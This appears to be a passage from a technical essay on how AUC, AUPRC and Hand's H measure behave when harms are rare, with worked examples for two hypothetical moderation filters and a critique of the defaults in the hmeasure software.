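Rarity alone doesn't seem to make AUC misleading. An AUC of 0.95 means that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one 95% of the time, whether the base rate is 0.01% or 50%. Readers misinterpret it if they take it to mean that most alerts will be correct.

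But the invariance holds only if the harmless items are of the same kind in both test sets. Richardson and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. AUC didn't change when they added randomly chosen class 0 items to the test set, but it rose towards 1 when they added copies of the lowest-scoring class 0 item, while AUPRC stayed the same.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. If a share e of the harmless items in the enlarged test set are new ones that score below every harmful item, then

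new AUC = 1 − (1 − e)·(1 − old AUC).

With nine such easy items for each original one, an AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.98. The filter still raises the same number of false alarms at any threshold someone might use. Much real traffic is probably easy, since a request for a soup recipe looks nothing like an attack. A vendor who tests a misuse filter on all traffic will therefore report a higher AUC than one who tests the same filter on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Richardson and colleagues reply, correctly, that the higher AUC reflects an easier task, but anyone who compares the two vendors' figures needs to know that the tasks differed.

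### Most of the area is out of reach

Rarity also limits the part of the ROC curve that an operator can use. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and the operator wants at least one flag in ten to be right. TPR/FPR must then be at least 111, by the odds formula. Since the TPR can't exceed 1, the FPR can't exceed 0.9%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the limit is 0.09%.

AUC still includes the other 99.1% of the horizontal axis, or 99.9% in the second case. If two filters perform equally at FPRs above 0.9%, but below that one catches every harmful message and the other catches none, their AUCs differ by at most 0.009. With 200 harmful items and many harmless ones in the test set, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01, by the usual approximation. Sampling error could therefore hide the difference between a filter that is excellent for this operator and one that is useless.

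Rarity can make the ranking by AUC wrong only if the ROC curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a given dataset, one curve lies above another everywhere in the ROC plot exactly when it does so in the plot of precision against TPR. This is because, with the numbers of harmful and harmless items fixed, the filter with the lower FPR at the same TPR has the higher precision.

When the curves do cross, AUC and AUPRC can disagree sharply about which classifier is better. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 20 items of class 1 and 2,000 of class 0, one curve has an AUC of 0.813 and the other 0.875. The first has an AUPRC of 0.514, because its classifier ranks more than half of the class 1 items near the top, while the second has an AUPRC of only 0.038.

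In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers that both have an AUC of 0.8. In the first, class 1 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and most class 0 scores are low. In the second, class 0 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and most class 1 scores are high. These distributions give the ROC curves TPR = FPR^(1/4) for the first classifier and TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)^4 for the second. The next table follows from these formulas.

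| FPR | TPR of the first classifier | TPR of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 32% | 4% |
| 10% | 56% | 34% |
| 50% | 84% | 94% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 28%. At a base rate of 0.1% and an FPR of 0.1%, 15% of the first classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 0.4% of the second's. Anyone looking for rare harms would choose the first, unless a miss were so bad that it justified flagging a third of all traffic.

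Saito and Rehmsmeier found the same thing in real data. They tested four programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs (small regulatory molecules) and, as a baseline, a general program for predicting how RNA folds. On a set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106. It performed better at low FPRs, which makes it the better choice for a biologist who wants to check the most promising candidates in the laboratory.

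### What AUPRC rewards

These examples make AUPRC look attractive because it reflects precision, the share of a reviewer's flagged items that are actually harmful, which falls when harm gets rarer. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe an operating point with 500 correct flags and 160 false alarms on a balanced dataset. With ten times as many class 0 items, the same point gives 1,600 false alarms. The ROC plot looks identical in both cases, but the plot of precision against TPR shows precision dropping from about 75% to about 25%.

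That is a good argument for plotting precision, but it doesn't show that the area under the precision-recall curve is better than ROC AUC for choosing between classifiers. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that in general it is not.

They start by writing both areas as averages over thresholds set at the scores of the harmful items:

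AUC = 1 − average of FPR,

AUPRC = 1 − π0 · average of (FPR / share of all items flagged).

The only difference that depends on the classifier is the division by the flagged share, which makes false alarms count for more at thresholds where the classifier flags few items. The base rate enters only through π0, which is the same for every classifier on a given dataset. (The flagged share varies between classifiers, so replacing AUC with AUPRC is no obvious cure for Hand's objection either.)

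Their second theorem is about how correcting one mistake in a classifier's ranking changes AUC and AUPRC. When items are ranked by score, a mistake is a harmless item directly above a harmful one, and swapping the two corrects it. Every such swap raises AUC by the same amount, wherever it is in the ranking, but a swap nearer the top raises AUPRC by more.

Swapping a harmful item at rank k + 1 with a harmless item at rank k adds 1/(n0·n1) to AUC and p/(k·n1) to AUPRC, where n1 is the number of harmful items, n0 is the number of harmless items, and p is the precision at rank k + 1 before the swap. In the example of the million messages with 1,000 harmful ones, a swap at rank 100, with a precision of 50%, adds more than 50,000 times as much to AUPRC as a swap at rank 100,000, with a precision of 0.9%.

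The theorem's claim about AUPRC holds only if precision doesn't rise much down the ranking, a condition the theorem leaves out. Suppose the top ten items are harmless, the next ten harmful, the 21st harmless and the 22nd harmful. Correcting the lower mistake by swapping the 21st and 22nd items then raises AUPRC more than twice as much as swapping the 10th and 11th. A decent classifier's precision usually falls down the ranking, so this exception hardly affects the argument.

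McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, not on how rare class 1 is. They recommend AUC when nobody knows how people will use the classifier. They also recommend it when misses are much worse than false alarms, because the threshold will then be low and mistakes in ranking the highest-scoring items won't change which items score above it. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the worse error and fairness between groups is not a concern, for example when choosing a few molecules for costly drug trials.

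AUPRC can favor the wrong filter when a harm is severe. At a base rate of 0.1%, filter A has an AUPRC of 0.23 and filter B 0.018, so someone comparing them by AUPRC would choose A, however bad a miss is. But B has the lower loss if a miss is worse than about 140 false alarms, as it surely is for some harms. AUPRC changes with a harm's rarity, which is a reason to look at the top of the ranking, but not with its severity, which is a reason to look further down.

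The advice to use AUC when misses are especially harmful gives the right answer in that example only above that miss ratio. The argument for treating all mistakes alike also assumes that nobody knows where the threshold will be. Operators looking for rare harms at least know that the threshold won't be in the bottom half of the ranking. A swap at rank 600,000 therefore doesn't help them, although it adds as much to AUC as any other swap.

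### Groups with different base rates

The third theorem of McDermott and colleagues is about fairness. Suppose the items come from two groups and the scores are calibrated in the group with the lower base rate. As that base rate approaches zero, the mistake whose correction would most increase AUPRC almost certainly involves only items from the other group. This is because calibrated scores in a group with hardly any harm are nearly all low, so its mistakes are far down the ranking.

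They tested this on artificial data with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, and a starting AUC of 0.85. One procedure took 50 steps, each time correcting the mistake whose correction most improved the chosen metric, AUC or AUPRC. The other shuffled the scores slightly at random, in several ways, and kept the version with the best overall AUC or AUPRC. Selecting by AUC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and with random shuffling it even lowered the AUC within the 1% group. The samples were tiny. The shuffling experiment used 100 items per group, so the 1% group had only one class 1 item, and the results were averaged over 20 such datasets.

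The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets (on income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care) and compared groups by sex and by race, eight comparisons in all. The larger the ratio between the two groups' base rates, the more AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group relative to AUC (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002). Where the base rates were similar, results were mixed. No ratio was above 3 and no group had a base rate below 9%, so these tests are weak evidence of how large the effect is for rare harms.

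In content moderation, the groups could be languages. A platform that selects a filter by AUPRC over all its traffic will tend to get one that works best in the languages where hateful posts are most common. This might be defensible if the platform wants to remove as many hateful posts as possible, but it should be a deliberate choice. Computing AUPRC separately for each language would at least reveal the differences between them.

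### How the belief spread

McDermott and colleagues used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUC when classes are unequal in size. Of the 424 papers they found making the claim, 167 cited no source for it and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended precision-recall curves for such data but never said that AUPRC should replace AUC.

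*VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for classifying rare items, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for this claim. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) is more careful. It rejects both AUC and AUPRC for applications that must limit the share of false flags. AUC places no limit on that share, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of TPR without requiring a minimum.

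Richardson and colleagues agree that performance at low FPRs often matters most, but they would measure it with the area under that part of the ROC curve, which, like the full AUC, doesn't depend on the base rate. In their antibody example, a state-of-the-art model beat a simple one by only 0.02 in AUC (0.89 against 0.87) but by 0.07 in the area up to an FPR of 10%.

### Moving AUPRC to a reference base rate

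A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.10 is poor when 10% of the test items are harmful but impressive when 0.1% are. The next table gives the AUPRC of filters A and B at four base rates, with everything else held fixed.

| Base rate | AUPRC of A | AUPRC of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.018 |
| 0.01% | 0.034 | 0.0018 |

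Even the filters' AUPRC ranking reverses at a base rate of about 11%. A laboratory using AUPRC would recommend B if it tested them on a balanced dataset and A if it tested them on real traffic.

This also happened in a medical competition. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on systems that 11 teams built to spot early cancer in images of the oesophagus. About 12% of the test images showed cancer or its precursors, a far higher share than in routine check-ups. The organizers therefore also scored each system on 1,000 resampled test sets, which kept all the normal images but only enough abnormal ones to give a ratio of 100 to 1. Team IMSY had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, 0.822, but team UT had the highest median AUPRC at 100 to 1, 0.532.

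Simple corrections don't make AUPRC comparable across test sets with different base rates. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the base rate, dividing by it, and rescaling so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. AUPRC still varied with the base rate after each correction, because the size of the base rate's effect depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. Flach and Kull redesign the plot instead in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*.

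A more direct repair is to choose a reference base rate π* and recompute the precision at every threshold from the measured TPR and FPR:

precision at π* = π*·TPR / (π*·TPR + (1 − π*)·FPR).

The area under this precision, plotted against TPR, is the AUPRC that the classifier would have at π*. Giving every harmless item in the test set the same extra weight produces the same AUPRC, and the resampling by Jaspers and colleagues approximates this weighting. The formula fits their results well. IMSY's system, which had an AUC of 0.920, had a precision of 32% at a TPR of 90% on the full test set, which implies an FPR of about 27%. At 100 to 1, the formula then gives a precision of 3.3%, and the median over the resampled sets was 3.5%.

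Reweighting doesn't make up for having too few harmless items in the test set. With 1,000 harmless items, the smallest measurable FPR above zero is 0.1%. At a reference base rate of 0.01%, estimated precision is then 100% if no harmless item scores above the threshold and at most 9% if one does. A single odd item could therefore decide which of two filters has the higher AUPRC. Reweighting also doesn't help if the harmless items in the test set are harder or easier to classify than those in real traffic.

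The method of drawing the precision-recall curve also affects the AUPRC, especially for filters that give only a few distinct scores. Precision doesn't change linearly with recall between two operating points. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with one operating point, at a TPR of 2%, joining that point to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an AUPRC of 0.50, but the correct value is 0.031.

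AUC needs none of these repairs for measuring how well filters rank items. A developer can test on a set that is half harmful, which takes far less labelling than finding 100 harmful messages among a million, and the AUC will carry over to real traffic if the items of each class are representative. But because AUC doesn't change with the base rate, no value below 1 is enough to predict how many alerts will be false. For that, an operator needs the base rate and the TPR and FPR at the threshold in use. The ROC curve includes that TPR and FPR, but the area under it doesn't determine them.

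## How does the H measure fix the weighting of errors?

The H measure keeps the average minimum loss from Hand's derivation, but the classifier's scores no longer determine the weights. The evaluator chooses a severity distribution w(c) before seeing any classifier, then uses it to calculate the average minimum loss, L = ∫ Lmin(c)·w(c) dc, for every classifier.

L is hard to read on its own, because it is tiny whenever harm is rare. Hand therefore compares it with the loss of a classifier that can't separate the classes at all. An operator with such a classifier has two sensible policies. Flagging everything has a loss of c·π0, and flagging nothing has a loss of (1 − c)·π1. Flagging everything is better when c·π0 < (1 − c)·π1, which simplifies to c < π1 because π0 and π1 sum to 1. In terms of the miss ratio, the switch comes at R = π0/π1, which is 999 for the million messages. The reference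 loss averages the better policy's loss over w:

Lref = π0 ∫ c·w(c) dc (from 0 to π1) + π1 ∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc (from π1 to 1).

The H measure is

H = 1 − L/Lref.

It is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one.

### What a value of H means

H is the share of the reference operator's expected loss that a classifier removes. The reference operator picks the better of the two trivial policies for each value of c, so Hand and Anagnostopoulos are slightly imprecise when they describe it in the *Notes* as a classifier that assigns items to classes at random. The next table shows the share of the operator's loss that filters A and B remove at single miss ratios.

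| Miss ratio R | Loss removed by filter A | By filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 59% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 45% |

No entry is negative, because the minimum loss assumes that the operator ignores a filter whenever using it would do more harm than good.

H is a weighted average of such a column. The weight at each c is w(c) times the reference loss at that c, so for a given w(c), the severities at which a useless classifier has the highest loss count most. The reference loss peaks at c = π1, where the two trivial policies have equal loss. If all of w's weight is there, H equals the maximum of TPR − FPR on the ROC curve, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. It is 0.60 for A and 0.90 for B.

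With a uniform w, H is the Brier skill score of the calibrated scores, meaning the fraction by which their mean squared error is lower than that of a forecast that gives every item the base rate. This is 0.22 for A and 0.017 for B. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, shows that the same number is the average of TPR − FPR over probability thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. A threshold of 90% therefore counts as much as one of 5%, even for an operator who would only use one of them.

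Fixing w has a drawback, which Hand acknowledges. If all classifiers have the same distribution over cost shares, they can't also have the same distribution over FPRs, except in artificial cases. So someone who thinks in FPRs could object that H averages over different FPRs for different classifiers, much as Hand objects that AUC averages over different costs. Hand answers that the relative cost of the errors is a property of the problem, while the operator chooses the FPR. That seems right for a filter that blocks messages, but less so for a monitor whose alert limit someone has set in advance.

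### From test data to H

The calculation starts from the ROC curve of the test data. Items with the same score get a single straight segment, because the scores don't rank them against each other. If one harmful item ties with three harmless ones, the curve moves diagonally, up by one harmful item and across by three harmless ones.

The next step is to straighten the curve by replacing it with its upper convex hull, the tightest outline that never bends inwards. Every corner of the hull is the best operating point for some range of c. The range changes from one corner to the next at

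c = π1·ΔTPR / (π1·ΔTPR + π0·ΔFPR),

where ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the differences between the two corners. This is simply the share of harmful items among those that lie between the corners. For filter A, the formula gives the two break-even points from the earlier example, c = 0.0004 and c = 0.375.

What remains is to add up the loss over these ranges:

L = Σ [π0·FPR·∫ c·w(c) dc + π1·(1 − TPR)·∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc],

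with one term for each corner and the integrals taken over that corner's range. If w is a Beta distribution, the integrals are incomplete beta functions, which any statistics package can evaluate.

Using the hull can change the result a lot. One of Hand's artificial examples has three ROC curves. The first has an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, but sags so deeply in one place that the area under its hull is 0.75. The other two have AUCs of 0.75 and coincide with their hulls. With Beta(2,2) as the severity distribution, H is 0.348 for the first and 0.293 and 0.286 for the others, so the classifier with the lowest AUC has the highest H. Hand justifies using the hull on the grounds that an operator can achieve any point on it by choosing at random between two thresholds in the right proportion.

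This is true of an operator who knows where the corners are. In practice, the same test data are used to find the corners and to measure the loss, so lucky runs in the ranking are counted as skill when the hull is used. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021), which gives algorithms for updating both measures as data arrive, notes that the hull inflates performance.

The inflation is worst when the test set contains few harmful items. Suppose it has one harmful item among many harmless ones, and the scores are pure noise. If a share u of the harmless items outscores the harmful one, the hull runs straight from (0,0) to (u,1), and the area under it is 1 − u/2. Since u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the area averages 0.75, although the AUC averages 0.5. H is therefore positive on average, even though the scores are noise. The inflation shrinks as the number of harmful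 items grows, and an operator can avoid it by finding the hull's corners on one dataset and measuring the loss at those thresholds on another. That would also partly answer the objection of Flach and colleagues that operators miss the best threshold.

### Why a Beta distribution, and which one

Hand would prefer experts to choose the distribution w(c) for each problem. But part of AUC's appeal is that everyone gets the same value from the same data, so he also wanted a standard distribution. He rejected the obvious candidate, the uniform distribution, because it treats extreme values of c as just as likely as moderate ones, which is true of few real problems. At either extreme, one of the two errors has no weight, so the right policy doesn't depend on the scores.

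A Beta distribution has a density proportional to c^(α−1)·(1 − c)^(β−1), which falls to zero at both ends if α and β are greater than 1. Hand suggested Beta(2,4) for someone who thinks misses are probably the worse error. It peaks at c = 1/4, where R = 3, and puts 81% of its weight below c = 0.5. He wanted a standard distribution that doesn't require anyone to decide which error is worse, so it had to be symmetric. There is no principled way to choose among the symmetric Betas, and Hand writes that he picked Beta(2,2) "arbitrarily". He argues that using one arbitrary distribution for all classifiers is still better than using a different one for each.

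The H measure can rank two classifiers in the opposite order from AUC. Hand compared two logistic regressions on a small dataset of bank customers. The first used facts such as age and number of children, and the second used mortgage and loan payments. The second had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567), but the first had the slightly higher H (0.038 against 0.035).

Users with rare classes were unhappy with the symmetric weighting. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, mention two who wrote to them, with base rates of 0.024 and 0.00032. If both errors are equally bad and only 0.032% of items belong to class 1, assigning everything to class 0 does almost no harm, and a classifier is hardly needed. People who build classifiers for rare classes normally do so because missing a case is serious. In card fraud, a false alarm may take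 a phone call and a little of a bank employee's time, while a missed fraud can easily cost thousands of dollars.

These users didn't want to choose a distribution themselves, so Hand and Anagnostopoulos looked for a new standard one. Drawing on the KS statistic, which fixes c at π1, they proposed a distribution with its mode at π1. With 1,000 legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one, c = π1 makes a missed fraud as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

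The reasoning is odd given that Hand's 2009 paper called the KS choice of costs "almost certainly inappropriate" because people make it for convenience and not by considering how severe the errors are. Placing the mode at π1 has the same problem, since it means guessing severity entirely from rarity.

Many Beta distributions have their mode at π1. Hand and Anagnostopoulos first considered Beta(2, 1/π1), which becomes Beta(2, 2) when the classes are equal in size. They rejected it because its results depend on which class is labelled 1, and that choice shouldn't affect the severity of a missed harm. At a base rate of 0.1%, the distribution is Beta(2, 1000), which is concentrated near c = 0.001. If we swap the labels, the new class 1 makes up 99.9% of the items, and the formula gives Beta(2, 1.001) for the new cost share, 1 − c. The original c then follows Beta(1.001, 2), which is spread over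 the whole range.

To remove the asymmetry, they required that α + β be the same whatever the base rate. With a sum of 3, this gives Beta(1 + π1, 1 + π0), which has been the default ever since. They mistakenly write in the conclusion that the new standard also reduces to Beta(2, 2) for balanced classes, when it reduces to Beta(1.5, 1.5). Their statement is true of the candidate they rejected and may be left over from an earlier draft.

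For the two filters, the candidates give very different values of H.

| Severity distribution (base rate 0.1%) | H of filter A | H of filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 0.22 | 0.017 |
| Beta(2,2), the 2009 default | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| Beta(1 + π1, 1 + π0), the default since 2012 | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Beta(2, 1/π1), rejected | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The new default and the rejected candidate have the same mode, c = 0.001, but they rank the filters in opposite orders, so the mode alone does not determine the ranking. Whether the default suits harms that are severe as well as rare depends mostly on how it distributes weight across the other values of c.

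### Entering one's own guess

Hand and Anagnostopoulos also give a formula for operators who have some idea of the costs. If c̃ is the guessed cost share, the formula sets

α = (k − 2)·c̃ + 1 and β = (k − 2)·(1 − c̃) + 1, with k ≥ 3.

The mode is then c̃ for every k, and a larger k makes the distribution narrower. The default is c̃ = π1 and k = 3. An expert who finds it easier to say that one miss is as bad as R̃ false alarms can set c̃ = 1/(1 + R̃).

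Choosing k is harder than choosing c̃. The formula gives the distribution a statistician would reach by starting from a uniform one and observing k − 2 cases, a share c̃ of which came out as 1. The default k = 3 is therefore equivalent to a single observation. The results below are for an operator who guesses that a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, so that c̃ = 0.01.

| k | Distribution | Average cost share |
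|---|---|---|
| 3 | Beta(1.01, 1.99) | 0.34 |
| 12 | Beta(1.1, 10.9) | 0.092 |
| 102 | Beta(2, 100) | 0.020 |
| 1,002 | Beta(11, 991) | 0.011 |

If an operator enters a guess for the cost share but leaves k at 3, the guess has little effect on the H measure. The average cost share approaches the guess only when k is in the hundreds.

Flores and colleagues find the intuition behind the H measure opaque and would rather ask experts for an interval of plausible thresholds than encode their beliefs in a Beta distribution. They trace the idea of bounds to a 1999 paper by Adams and Hand, who noted that experts can rarely state an exact cost ratio but can often say which values it lies between. Asking for an interval seems more practical for most moderation teams, because someone who is confident that a miss is as bad as 50 to 500 false alarms has no obvious way to turn that into a k. But the definition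 of H doesn't require a Beta distribution, so the team could use a w(c) that is zero outside the interval.

Hand advises researchers to report two values of H, one using the distribution they chose for their own problem and one using the standard distribution so that other people can compare results. Hand and Anagnostopoulos repeated this advice in 2012, adding that more often than not researchers know something useful about how serious each kind of error is.

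Since 2012, however, standard H values have been comparable only between tests with the same base rate, because the default severity distribution now depends on π1, as the losses do. At the real base rate of 0.1%, H is 0.29 for filter A and 0.025 for filter B. On a test set that is half harmful, the default distribution is Beta(1.5, 1.5) and H is 0.44 for A and 0.83 for B, so a developer who used that set would pick B instead of A. The remedy is the same as for AUPRC, except that the base rate of real traffic has to replace π1 in both the loss and w.

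If the future base rate is uncertain, the *Notes* suggest calculating H for many values of π1 and averaging the results, with Beta(2,2) as the standard distribution for π1. This distribution peaks at one half, so it would be a poor choice for rare harms. Operators may not know whether 0.01% or 0.1% of their traffic is harmful, but they do know that the rate is far below 50%.

### Proper scoring rules

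A scoring rule assigns a loss to a probability estimate once the true class is known. It is strictly proper if only the true probability has the lowest average loss, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a different one. Squared error and log loss are strictly proper. Hand and Anagnostopoulos show in the *Notes* that the loss underlying H is also strictly proper.

Suppose an item is harmful with probability η, the classifier's estimate is q, and the operator flags the item whenever q exceeds c. For values of c below q, the operator flags it and loses c if it is harmless. For values above q, the operator leaves it alone and loses 1 − c if it is harmful. The expected loss, averaged over w, is

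(1 − η) ∫ c·w(c) dc (from 0 to q) + η ∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc (from q to 1).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is (q − η)·w(q). For any w that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, the loss falls until q reaches η and rises afterwards, so q = η is the only minimum.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) reached the same loss four years before Hand's paper, in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. They wanted to understand boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and asked what all proper scoring rules have in common. Every proper scoring rule is a mixture of cost-weighted misclassification losses, a result that goes back to work from the 1960s to the 1980s, so choosing a scoring rule amounts to choosing a w(c). Squared error corresponds to a uniform w. Log loss corresponds to 1/(c·(1 − c)), which grows without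 limit at both ends, and the loss used in boosting puts even more weight on the extremes. Plain error counting puts all the weight at c = 0.5.

Buja and colleagues also proposed the Beta family for w. They listed α = β = 2 as a new loss between squared error and error counting, and explained how to centre a Beta on a particular cost by its mean or its mode. Their paper therefore already contained both the 2009 default and the idea behind the k formula. They used these losses mainly to fit models, whereas Hand used them to compare finished classifiers. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later learned of the earlier derivation and credit it in the *Notes*.

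Properness concerns operators who take the scores at face value and set the threshold at c, but the hull calculation finds the best threshold for each c from the ranking, so better calibration can't raise H. The *Notes* propose estimating H by drawing values of c at random from w and using each one directly as the threshold. The two methods agree if the scores are calibrated, but can give very different results if not. Suppose filter A reports a score of 0.9 for its high-scoring messages and 0.1 for all the others. With the current default, the hull still gives H = 0.29. Using c itself as the threshold gives about −14, because for every c below 0.1 the operator flags all million messages. A vendor who reports H should say which method produced it, since the hull method describes the filter after recalibration and the other describes it as delivered.

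### The area under the cost curve

Flach and colleagues argue that anyone who does want to assume optimal thresholds already had a simpler measure. Drummond and Holte's cost curve shows the lowest achievable loss at each value of the skew z, which combines the cost share with the base rate. At skew z the loss at an operating point is

z·FPR + (1 − z)·(1 − TPR),

so each operating point is a straight line on the plot, and the cost curve follows whichever line is lowest. The area under the curve is the average minimum loss if every z is equally likely.

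By their account, Hand averaged over c instead of z, which makes H depend on the base rate, and replaced the uniform distribution with Beta(2,2), which turns the straight lines into curves. They consider neither change better justified than the original. Hand had written that dependence on the base rate is "clearly necessary" in a measure of loss, but they reply that the version with z measures loss without it.

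Hand is surely right that an operator's actual loss depends on the base rate. But the two measures are closer than the argument suggests. A change of variable turns the area under the cost curve into an H measure whose severity distribution is proportional to

1 / (c·π0 + (1 − c)·π1)³.

Like the uniform z in the defence of AUC, this assumes that rarer harms are more severe, so it only moves the base rate from the loss into the severity distribution. On the same scale as H, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the area under the cost curve gives filter A 0.43 and filter B 0.81 at any base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 2009 default gives A 0.14 and B 0.0007. The two measures rank the filters differently only because they assume different severities, and simpler geometry is no reason to believe one set of severities over the other.

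### What the software computes

Most people who report H use an R package called hmeasure. Its manual, *The H-Measure and Other Scalar Classification Performance Metrics* (Anagnostopoulos and Hand, 2019), describes a "severity ratio" that users can set. This is the cost of a false alarm divided by that of a miss, or 1/R in the notation used here. The default is π1/π0, which puts the mode of the severity distribution at c = π1.

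*Measuring classification performance*, the package's tutorial by Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams, shows why it helps to spread the weight around the mode by comparing two classifiers on a small medical dataset. At the usual threshold their error counts differ by one, so accuracy barely distinguishes them. H clearly favours the first classifier, even with the severity ratio set to 1, because that classifier's ROC curve is higher at many thresholds for which a false alarm and a miss are not exactly equally bad.

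However, the 2019 release defaults to Beta(2, 1/π1), the candidate that Hand and Anagnostopoulos rejected, instead of the published Beta(1 + π1, 1 + π0). The manual cites the first version of their 2012 preprint, so the software may follow an earlier draft. To get the published distribution, the user has to enter a negative severity ratio. The manual doesn't mention this option, and a negative value makes no sense as a ratio.

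A Python translation, also called hmeasure, behaves the same way. In its documentation's example of ten items, seven of them in class 1, the default call returns 0.189. A call with a severity ratio of −0.7 returns 0.183, the value given by the published distribution. The difference is small because the classes are nearly balanced. For the million messages, the package's default would give filter A an H of 0.56 and filter B 0.83, while the published default gives 0.29 and 0.025. The two defaults rank the filters in opposite order, so two teams could both report "the H measure with default settings" and recommend different filters.

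The asymmetry that led to the rejection also remains in the R package. The package converts text labels to 0 and 1 in alphabetical order, with a message to the user, so a team that used the labels "harmful" and "harmless" would have its harmful messages coded as class 0. The package would detect that the scores run the wrong way and reverse them, but it would then use Beta(2, 1.001) for the swapped cost share. Filter A would have an H of about 0.29 and filter B about 0.025, whereas B would have ranked first if the team had coded harmful as 1 and harmless as 0.

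The package also takes π1 from the test data, and its main function has no argument for the base rate of real traffic. Setting the severity ratio changes only w, not the class shares in the loss. Anyone who tests on a sample with a higher share of harmful items than real traffic has to calculate H from the ROC curve by hand or repeat the harmless items until the shares match real traffic.

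## Does the default Beta suit harms that are both rare and severe?

The default severity distribution, Beta(1 + π1, 1 + π0), peaks at a cost share equal to the base rate. For the million messages, a miss at that peak is as bad as 999 false alarms, which seems about right for a severe harm. But the distribution is so wide that only 2% of its weight is on cost shares where a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. H therefore depends almost entirely on how well a filter would handle mild harms, and for severe harms it can rank the worse filter higher.

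### Where the weight lies

A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α + β). In the default, α + β is always 3, so the mean is (1 + π1)/3, or about one third for any rare harm. At a cost share of one third, a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm. With a base rate of 0.1%, the density falls in almost a straight line, from about 2 near c = 0 to zero at c = 1.

| Miss ratio R | Weight under the default (base rate 0.1%) | Weight under Beta(2,2) |
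|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (a false alarm is worse) | 25% | 50% |
| 1 to 10 | 58% | 48% |
| 10 to 99 | 15% | 2.3% |
| 99 to 999 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 999 or more | 0.2% | 0.0003% |

The default improves on Beta(2,2), but its median miss ratio is only 2.4. If a false alarm cost 5 dollars and a missed fraud 5,000 in Hand and Anagnostopoulos's card fraud example, the miss ratio would be 1,000, close to the default's mode. Yet 83% of the default's weight lies at ratios below 10, where a missed fraud would cost the bank less than 50 dollars.

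The mode is a poor guide here because the peak is nearly flat. The density at R = 9 is still 90% of the density at R = 999, and all the miss ratios above 99 are squeezed into cost shares between 0 and 0.01. The position of the peak also depends on the scale. Someone who thinks that a miss is as bad as a thousand false alarms, give or take a factor of three, is thinking in orders of magnitude, so the natural scale is the logarithm of R. The density of log R is proportional to

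c·(1 − c)·w(c), and hence to c^α·(1 − c)^β,

which peaks at c = α/(α + β), the mean of the Beta. On this scale the default peaks at R = 2.

Once harm is rare, the base rate hardly changes the default distribution either. If the base rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the distribution's mode falls by a factor of 10,000, but the mean only moves from 0.337 to 0.333.

The R package's help pages describe the default in two ways. According to R Documentation's *HMeasure {hmeasure}*, it makes misclassifying the rare class "a graver mistake". The package overview, R Documentation's *hmeasure-package {hmeasure}*, describes it as giving "a balanced view of misclassification costs". The second description fits the published distribution better, although the package's code uses the narrower distribution that Hand and Anagnostopoulos rejected.

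### What the default does to filters A and B

If the costs of one false alarm and one miss sum to 1, then at a base rate of 0.1% an operator without a useful filter has an average loss of 665 per million messages under the default Beta. Filter A removes 196 of this loss, so its H is 0.29, and filter B removes 16.6, so its H is 0.025.

The difference comes from the range of severities in which each filter is worth using. A beats both flagging nothing and flagging everything at miss ratios from 1.7 to 2,500, which hold 61% of the weight. B does so from 53 to 19,000, which includes most of the severe harms anyone would build a filter for but holds only 3.7% of the weight. All miss ratios of 99 or more together can add at most about 0.03 to any filter's H, so a developer could greatly improve a filter for severe harms and see almost no change in the score.

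B does even worse under Beta(2,2). If all the weight is at R = 1,000, though, H is 0.60 for A and 0.90 for B, which reverses the ranking and agrees with AUC. AUC is right here mostly by luck, since it would also rank B first at R = 20, where B is no better than having no filter. But switching from AUC to the default H to choose a filter for severe harms would have led to the wrong choice.

The problem gets worse as harms get rarer. When only one message in 10,000 is harmful, the default gives filter A an H of 0.05 and filter B an H of 0.003. Both look nearly worthless because the default typically treats a miss as two or three times as bad as a false alarm, which is too little to justify the false alarms at this base rate.

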